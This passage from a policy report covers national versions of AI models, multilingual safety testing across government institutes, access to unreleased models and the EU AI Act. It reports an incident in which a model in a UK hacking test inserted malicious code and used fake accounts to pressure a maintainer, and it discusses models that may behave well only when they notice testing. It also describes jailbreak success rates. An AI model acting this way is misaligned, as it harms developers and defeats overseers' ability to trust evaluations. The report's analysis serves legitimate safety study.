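The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But its standard of neutrality isn't itself neutral, because it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and a different administration might choose another. The order makes an exception for judgements the user can see, which resembles OpenAI's notices. Making such judgements visible would be a good minimum requirement for any government's version of a model.

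### How differently models answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how Chinese and American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They censored more even when asked in English, so language doesn't explain the gap.

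In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They looked for outright refusals, which are easier to count, and for answers that left out relevant facts without saying so. They found some refusals or omissions in models from every region, mostly suited to the provider's home audience.

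In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's.

These studies show that models from different countries answer political questions differently. They are weaker evidence about localisation, because the models also differ in age, size and training data. Pan and Xu chose subjects that China is known to censor, and questions on subjects sensitive in the United States or the UAE might produce a different ranking. A direct test would compare answers to the same questions from a provider's global model and the national version made from it. No published study has done this for the UAE version.

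### Pluralism or a lost standard

The accountability argument for national control also supports letting versions differ. OpenAI itself accepts that intelligence alone can't determine how to trade off one value against another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, which gives a small country reason to want some control over them. Estonia's app gives students better crisis advice than the global version would have, and Estonian voters can hold the people who made its changes to account.

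The argument against letting national versions differ is that a specification is much less useful if it describes only some versions of a model. An outsider can read the Model Spec and still not know how a ministry's copy behaves. A safety institute that tests the global model learns little about that copy, and a journalist who finds a strange answer can't tell whether it is a bug or the state's policy.

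If a company refused to build such a version, a government could still make its own. Computer Weekly reports that governments in the Middle East and Asia already run DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on their own machines and can tune them to any political line without permission. OpenAI can reasonably answer that its version at least comes with red lines. Albergotti thinks states will find models harder to control than social media because dissidents can also run small open models. That may help citizens, but not people working inside a ministry.

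The pluralist case is strong for differences in language, teaching style and local emergency services, and reasonable for omissions that the law requires and the user can see. It is weak for a political line that nobody outside the government can read. A provider could reduce much of this secrecy by publishing a supplement to its specification for each government customer, listing what it changed and why. It could do this for a civil service chatbot, for example, though classified systems would need an exception.

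### Do limits on severe harm move too?

OpenAI's rules separate political framing from severe harm, but tuning a model for political reasons might accidentally add or remove refusals, as tuning on harmless data has done.

In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, which suggests that strict political censorship doesn't make a developer's models strict about harm. The result doesn't show that censorship caused the weakness, because DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training.

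The security company CrowdStrike found a more direct link in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant political details to some of the requests. Without these details, 19 percent of the programs had security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, but it couldn't inspect the training. The result covers only insecure code from one model and doesn't show that political tuning makes a model more likely to help with weapons.

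A limit can also change in practice when versions of a model define its terms differently. OpenAI's list of severe harms includes terrorism and persecution, and governments disagree about what counts as either. Suppose an interior ministry's version has learned to describe peaceful critics as extremists, and an official asks it to rank a list of people by how often they criticise the government. The global model might classify this as help with persecution, while the ministry's version might classify it as counter-terrorism, even though the written limit is the same for both.

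Small changes in refusals are much harder to detect than political differences. Suppose one version complies with a share *p* of harmful requests and another with a share *q*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

requests for each version. For a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 36 percent in political refusals, 19 questions are enough. If tuning doubled compliance with requests for help with weapons from 1 to 2 percent, the tester would need about 2,300. The formula assumes independent requests, so rewording the same few requests many times wouldn't be enough.

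A provider could compare a national version with its standard model before delivery, since it has both. OpenAI's localisation policy doesn't commit the company to making this comparison or publishing the result. Outside testers would need the government's permission as well as the provider's to test a version that only officials can access.

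## Do national safety tests add up to a shared picture?

Few governments have the staff or the access to test every important model themselves, so most will rely partly on tests that other governments have run. That works only if a result from one country's safety institute means the same thing in another. The evidence on this mainly covers tests of hosted closed models and open-weight models. Nationally adapted models add to the work because each new version needs its own tests.

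### What makes two tests comparable

Suppose institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa each report that a model handled 85 percent of harmful requests safely. The two figures mean the same thing only if the institutes used the same model version, prompts, settings, judge and threshold for counting a response as safe.

The exact version of a model being tested can be hard to identify. Even if the provider releases no update, a company serving the model may round its weights to save memory, which can alter its behaviour. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to record the version, the company serving it and every setting.

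Those settings include how random the model's answers are, how long it may reason, whether its safeguards are on and how many attempts the tester makes. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 2 percent of the time, a tester who asks once will probably miss it, but one who asks 50 times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one harmful answer.

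The judge is the person or model that scores the answers, and the threshold is the rule for what counts as a failure. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) shows how much the threshold matters. Dahir gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. He sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and "unclear", which covers gibberish, off-topic text and replies in the wrong language. The table shows how many answers fell into each group.

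| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Given the same 200 answers, an institute that counts refusals would report that Aya is 78 points less safe in Somali than in English, while one that counts compliance would report that it is 13 points safer.

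Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests, and rated only 2 percent of Llama's and Aya's answers helpful, none of Qwen's and 32 percent of Gemma's. Much of the models' apparent safety in Somali therefore comes from their inability to answer well in the language. A model that is too weak in Somali to help a criminal may stop being safe once someone improves its Somali, which is what a national adaptation project sets out to do. The study is small, and one native speaker verified the translations and checked the machine judge's labels.

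### Duplication, conflict and unequal access

If ten institutes ask the same published model the same questions, nine of them are mostly confirming the first one's results. Some repetition is useful because it shows whether a result depends on one institute's equipment. It becomes fragmentation when it occupies staff who could have tested something else. For example, ten governments could all learn how a model handles hacking requests in English while none learns how it handles them in Telugu.

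Conflicting verdicts do more damage when the tests aren't comparable. If one institute clears a model for use in hospitals and another advises against it, a health ministry in a third country needs to know why. If the institutes used matching methods, their disagreement points to a real difference, perhaps in local law or in how much risk each government accepts. Otherwise, the ministry can pick whichever verdict it prefers.

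Unequal access to unreleased models is the hardest of these problems for testers to solve, because an institute that never receives a model has no result to compare. It also learns about a dangerous ability later than the governments that tested the model, so it has less time to prepare.

### The international network

The main attempt to prevent fragmentation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and took its present name in December 2025, when members met in San Diego. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain is coordinating the network's work in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which describes a new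 focus on the science of evaluation. (AISI is the AI Security Institute.)

The American government also sees the network as a place to pursue its own interests. Its member, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI wants testing practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

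The network produces guidance and joint exercises, but it can't force a company to hand over a model, a member to run a test or anyone to act on the result.

Members completed the *Best Practice* document, their first full piece of guidance, around a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It addresses most of the problems above. It advises testers to always score answers by the same rules, though they may adjust the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. They should tune those prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, check a machine judge's verdicts against human ones, keep complete logs and publish a margin of error.

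But the document covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards (including automated tests of refusals), tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Two members could therefore follow all of it and still have no agreed way to measure whether a model refuses to help a terrorist. The network plans to work on agents next.

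India, China and the Gulf states do not belong to the network, although members arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. China's absence is probably the most serious because Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models. Members can still test those models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they have no shared forum for comparing results with Chinese testers. The Gulf states host large data centres for frontier models and India is training its own, so their oversight bodies would also have something to contribute.

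### The test in ten languages

The network's second joint exercise, in February 2025, is the best evidence on whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States. Singapore led the work and ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

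The team tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. A full set for one language had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. A third model evaluated every answer, then people who knew the language checked its evaluations and overruled it where they disagreed.

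On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which, so a ministry choosing between Mistral and Gemma can't use the scores. They also list both models at 20 to 30 billion weights. That fits Gemma 2, but the open version of Mistral Large at the time had 123 billion, so an outsider who wanted to repeat the test couldn't be sure which model to download.

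Individual results differed much more than the averages. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category. In French, both models responded acceptably to over 90 percent of ordinary harmful requests. They also resisted over 90 percent of the jailbreaks that disguised forbidden words, but only 20 percent of those that manipulated the format of the answer. A test with a different mix of jailbreaks would have produced a very different French score.

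The results for Farsi and Cantonese may look better than they would have on the full test, because the Canadian team translated only part of the material into these languages and left out the jailbreaks. Of 496 Farsi answers, 21 were unacceptable when the matching English answers were acceptable. In one case, the Farsi answer advised a user to talk directly to a neighbour who was making illegal guns, while the English answer advised avoiding contact and calling the authorities. The models did about as well in Cantonese as in English, but they rarely answered fully in Cantonese, and one replied entirely in English half the time.

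Some differences between countries' test results are legitimate. The Cantonese tester, working in Canada, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test, because Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A model that helped with the copying could therefore correctly pass in Canada and fail in Britain.

The machine judge was less reliable outside English. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, the figure was 5 percent or less. The judge usually erred by accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It also rejected a Farsi request for a ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan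 name because it endorsed illegal weapons, but did not flag the English version for this, where he was called Caleb.

Even these figures depend on what the judges are asked. The French testers report that human and machine judges agreed on 97 percent of answers when asked whether they were acceptable, but on only about 92 percent when asked whether they were refusals. An institute that relied on the machine alone could find a ten-point gap between Japanese and English results that came entirely from how the machine judged the answers.

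### When a ten-point gap is real

Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90 of 100 prompts in English and 80 of 100 in Malay. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 1.96 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10.

The gap is therefore 10 points, give or take 10. The model might be 20 points worse in Malay or no worse at all.

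Using the same prompts in both languages can narrow the margin. Some requests are hard for a model to handle safely in any language, and when the prompts match, that difficulty largely cancels out. Let *b* be the share of prompts the model handles acceptably only in English, and *c* the share it handles acceptably only in Malay. The margin for *n* matched prompts is then

1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n].

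If the model fails on ten prompts in both languages and on ten more in Malay alone, *b* is 0.10 and *c* is 0. The margin falls to about 6 points, so the ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the failures in one language are unrelated to those in the other, *b* is 0.18, *c* is 0.08 and the margin is 10 points again. Pairing gained Dahir almost nothing because Gemma refused all 100 of his English requests, so its English answers didn't show which requests were harder. His 40-point gap was large enough to be clear without pairing.

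With all 699 prompts from the joint exercise, even the unpaired margin would be under 4 points, so chance alone can't explain gaps of 10 to 15 points. Results for a single category are much less certain. Vij and colleagues were surprised that one model's privacy score was about 8 points lower in English than in its best language. But if the scores were 80 and 88 percent, the unpaired margin on 148 prompts would also be about 8 points, and choosing the best of several languages after seeing the results makes such a gap more likely to appear by chance. The other model's 14-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

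None of these margins allows for mistakes by the judge or the translator, and most of the results come from a single run.

### Agents are harder to compare

The third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and involved the same nine members. Singapore led the half that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models behaved safely in only about 40 percent of English tasks. The highest rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. Some scores in the earlier exercise on conversations had reached 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are less safe than chatbots.

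English was slightly ahead overall, but in some categories it was level with other languages or behind them. The two machine judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, usually because the judges were too lenient. Error rates this high make machine-judged comparisons between languages unreliable.

The other half, led by Britain, looked at how test settings affect hacking scores. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same tasks and changed one setting at a time. More randomness lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's, so the size of the gap between them depended on the setting. Doubling the amount of text each model could process per attempt made almost no difference. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so a low score may partly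 reflect the equipment and doesn't prove that a model is safe. A government would need the full logs to detect this problem.

### Who tested the models of 2026 before release

Better testing methods help only the institutes that are given a model to test. Outside China, which vets its own companies' public services, only the American and British governments appear to have tested 2026 frontier models before release.

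The United States has the most access. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and officials have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now also need government approval for the lists of partners that get their most capable cybersecurity models first. The White House calls this arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it dispute that.

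Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's models before release until September, when the company withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute also wouldn't get Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

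The White House had asked for the delay so that it could secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim for a model that is good at finding software flaws, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and they are exposed for longer if their government learns of the flaws later. The administration reversed course in October, but according to The Straits Times, it only permitted companies to share models with Britain and did not require them to.

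The EU had to wait for access to Mythos 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June export order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while companies such as Cisco and Dragos kept a preview version of Mythos. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after five months of negotiations, and is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By then, Mythos 5 had been out for three months and Anthropic was already offering its successor to selected American organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has since asked both companies for information, including about external evaluation.

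There is no public sign that Japan, South Korea, Singapore or the network's other members tested any closed frontier model of 2026 before release. Having national models doesn't seem to help, since South Korea has several and no company is obliged to give it early access to foreign ones.

Every institute has equal access to open-weight models because all of them can download a model on the day it is released, but by then it is too late to stop the release. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the American review process applies only to closed models. It therefore does not cover the open-weight models that many national projects build on.

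### Have any verdicts conflicted?

No two governments seem to have published opposite verdicts on the same frontier model in 2026. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two governments have rarely published full results on the same model.

The closest case is a disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic. In July, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic analysed the behaviour separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's training may have improved,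 or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. A government deciding whether to trust a newer model needs to know which, because a model that behaves well only during tests could still cause harm in use.

The investigation also exposed a choice that could easily lead to conflicting verdicts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its grounds were invalid. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly.

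Suppose a model attacks in 30 of 100 runs, and in 25 of those it first claims that the victim isn't real. An institute that counts every attack reports a rate of 30 percent, while one that excuses the 25 as a side effect of testing reports 5 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating attacks as important evidence of a fault in the model even when the model says it is in a simulation. The network's *Best Practice* document asks testers to report any such statements and discuss how they affect the result, but lets each institute decide whether the attacks count.

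## What Europe's sovereign AI projects do about safety

In 2026 most governments could test an unreleased model only if its provider, and often the White House, agreed. The European Commission has had stronger legal powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. These rules apply to both Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco, which raises the question of what European ownership of a model adds to them.

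### Duties for every general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

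The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the current text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can be a public authority, can be based anywhere and can give the model away for free. A ministry that publishes a national model may therefore have the same duties as a company.

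Every provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. None of these duties requires a provider to look for dangerous abilities or to train the model to refuse anything.

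Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. Under the Commission's strict reading, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts products with very many users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

### Extra duties for the largest models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Open-source models get no exemption at this level.

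A provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from hackers, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties cover most of the oversight tasks and apply whether the provider hosts the model or publishes its weights.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It covers deaths, serious property damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of medical records might qualify. But the Act exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a European version of the Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal work, would count as real-world testing.

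### The code of practice and the 2026 amendments

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

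Under a July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act, though it still assesses whether a code is adequate. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Providers get that presumption by following a formal European standard, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt if no suitable standard appears.

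The amendments to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027. A welfare office that builds such a system on a national model therefore has over a year longer before those rules apply to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, but for a small model the high-risk rules would matter most.

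### What the Commission can now do

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a young company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 percent of its turnover, five times the maximum rate for a large American provider.

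The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will test models. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the testers did, and it can appoint independent experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on voluntary agreements, has no comparable right.

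The regulation also provides much of the legal process that was missing when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings, open its file and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency it can act first and keep a model off the market, but only after an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Governments and companies that only use the model don't get the same right to reply.

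The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers. Days before enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The July amendments promise the office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the annual budget.

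Enforcement has been cautious so far. The Commission prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

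### When tuning a model makes someone a provider

Many national projects adapt a model that somebody else trained. In the Commission's view, whoever adapts a model should become a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for this is whether the further training takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

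A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Suppose a ministry takes a model with 70 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, and tunes it on 10 billion tokens of its own.

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
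- Tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 operations

The tuning takes 0.07 percent of the original computation. To reach a third, the ministry would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 500 times as many. Few organisations outside the large developers have that much text or computing power, and the Commission expects few modifiers to meet the test at present.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10^23 operations, which the ministry would reach at about 79 billion tokens. A project that continues pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Polish could therefore be a provider only because the original developer didn't disclose how much computing it used.

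A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties. When a customer tunes a model through the provider's service, the original provider may remain responsible, because the Commission looks at who controls the weights.

A company can also become a provider without changing a model. If a foreign developer's terms clearly exclude the EU and a European contractor builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats the contractor as the provider. The contractor would then have to document, and perhaps test, a model it knows little about.

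### What the one-third rule leaves uncovered

The rule uses computing power as a stand-in for risk, which works badly for safety training. Even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, using a tiny fraction of the original computation. The ministry in the example could do similar damage with 1/500 of the computing power set as the threshold.

The original provider's tests cover the original model, and the ministry has no duty as a model provider to repeat them for a locally fine-tuned version or an adapted open-weight model. This gap affects testing more than any other task. The Commission could use its broader criterion to argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes systemic risk. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But a ministry reading the guidelines today would reasonably conclude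 that it has no obligations as a provider.

The July amendments do apply to small and modified models for one kind of harm. They ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban has no computing threshold and covers open-source systems. The preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters. The EU could use the same approach for other harms, such as help with hacking.

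### Military and security uses

The Act's exclusion for systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. A system that Mistral builds solely for the forces would fall outside the Act.

The AI Act's military exclusion applies to systems rather than models, so Mistral keeps its ordinary duties for any model it also sells to civilians, and the AI Office can test the civilian version. But the Act gives nobody outside the defence ministry a right to see the military version's instructions, tests or incident reports. Many of these military systems are air-gapped, so the provider can't monitor their use either. A member state can fill the gap with its own military inspectorate, but the findings would probably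 be secret.

### Four projects

The table compares four projects. Two of them, the Swiss and the British, come from outside the EU, and a third has a Canadian partner.

| Project | Form of control | Where the model comes from | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Open weights, on-premise copies and a hosted service | Mistral trains its own | Largest models may exceed 10^25 operations |
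| Apertus | Open weights, with public data and code | Swiss public institutions trained it from scratch | About 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the line |
| Cohere with Aleph Alpha | Mainly on-premise and private cloud | Cohere trains its own; Aleph Alpha has made small models | No open-source exemption for weights limited to non-commercial use |
| Lumen Sovereign | In-country, including air-gapped | Cosine, a British company, trains it on a British supercomputer | Outside the Act unless it reaches the EU |

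**Mistral** has signed the code of practice. In Seoul in May 2024, it and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, but Mistral missed that deadline. The code requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, though a signatory sends the full document to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it was trained on at least 13.6 trillion tokens, which is fewer than Apertus used. Mistral hasn't published the number of training tokens. Because the model came out before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

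Mistral's older models did poorly in the Seoul National University study, where jailbreaks succeeded against Ministral-8B more often than against any other model. Those results predate the code, so they don't show how safe Mistral's current models are, but they are a reason to test them.

**Apertus** is the most open of the four. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger version matches the original model in the tuning example. Training that version took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63 percent of the computing that would trigger the extra duties.

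The Swiss team behind Apertus published the training data summary and code-of-practice documents that the EU asks for, although it could have argued that a free research release isn't commercial and falls outside the AI Act. Anyone can inspect the model's data, code and weights, which makes Apertus the best test of the claim that open national models are easier to audit. But openness doesn't provide funding for outside checks, and Switzerland isn't a member of the international network of testing institutes.

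Apertus's main weakness is that its developers can't correct copies of the model that other people have downloaded. If someone asks them to remove personal data that the model has learned, they provide a filter for the model's output and advise users to download a new version of the filter every six months. Users who ignore this advice still have the fault, and the same would be true if the fault were dangerous.

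**Cohere and Aleph Alpha** bring together a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses and a German company that shifted in 2024 from building large models to making software for running them in government and industry. Both signed the code. Cohere met the Paris deadline by publishing a framework that focuses more on likely harms in business use, such as insecure code and discrimination, than on catastrophic ones. That focus suits its customers, but it leaves outsiders with less information for judging how Cohere would respond if a future model turned out to be good at hacking.

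Cohere's Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would reach 10^25 training operations if trained on 15 trillion tokens. There is little outside evidence on safety. Cohere's small research model Aya 23 had the weakest English refusals in the Somali study, but it is older than the models the company sells to governments. The partners mostly offer private deployments, so their customers handle monitoring and decide when to install fixes.

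**Lumen Sovereign** is the newest and least proven of these projects. Cosine is designing it with BAE Systems, BT and several banks, and plans to train it entirely on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Thoughtworks puts the model's government backing at £500 million, but Britain set aside that same sum for its whole Sovereign AI Unit, so the model may be getting only part of it.

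The coalition's stated aims are to avoid lock-in, keep data in Britain, allow air-gapped use and satisfy British regulators. Only the last aim could involve the model's behaviour. Thoughtworks asks who will be able to challenge the model's answers, and through what process. If HSBC used those answers for customers in the EU, the AI Act's rules for systems could apply. Otherwise, Lumen's safety depends on Cosine, its customers and British regulators. The AI Security Institute is well placed to test Lumen and wouldn't need the US government's consent, which would be a clear benefit of having the developer in Britain.

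Lumen could be a large model. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the whole machine would take about 54 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The real run would take longer because other researchers share the machine, but a British model could cross that threshold without any EU duty applying.

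### What the sovereignty money buys

EU policy treats sovereignty and safety as largely separate subjects. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and the Cloud Sovereignty Framework both concentrate on who owns and controls a service. Thoughtworks points out that none of the proposed Act's four assurance levels specifies what happens when the infrastructure fails. Chatham House reports that the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, but these concern competition.

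Most of the money for Europe's sovereign AI projects is meant for computing capacity. The EU wants to mobilise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", planned sites with more than 100,000 chips each. Support for safety is much smaller and comes mainly through the AI Office, which in 2025 offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with testing. Public money for projects such as OpenEuroLLM also contributes to safety, because a transparent model helps the people who audit it. The EU could narrow the gap at little cost by making a safety evaluation a condition of using a gigafactory.

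That condition would be useful because the new sites will change which projects the law covers. A site with 100,000 chips like Isambard's could perform 10^25 operations in about three days at the same efficiency. European developers that now stay below the threshold because they lack computing power could cross it routinely.

### Does the law make European control safer?

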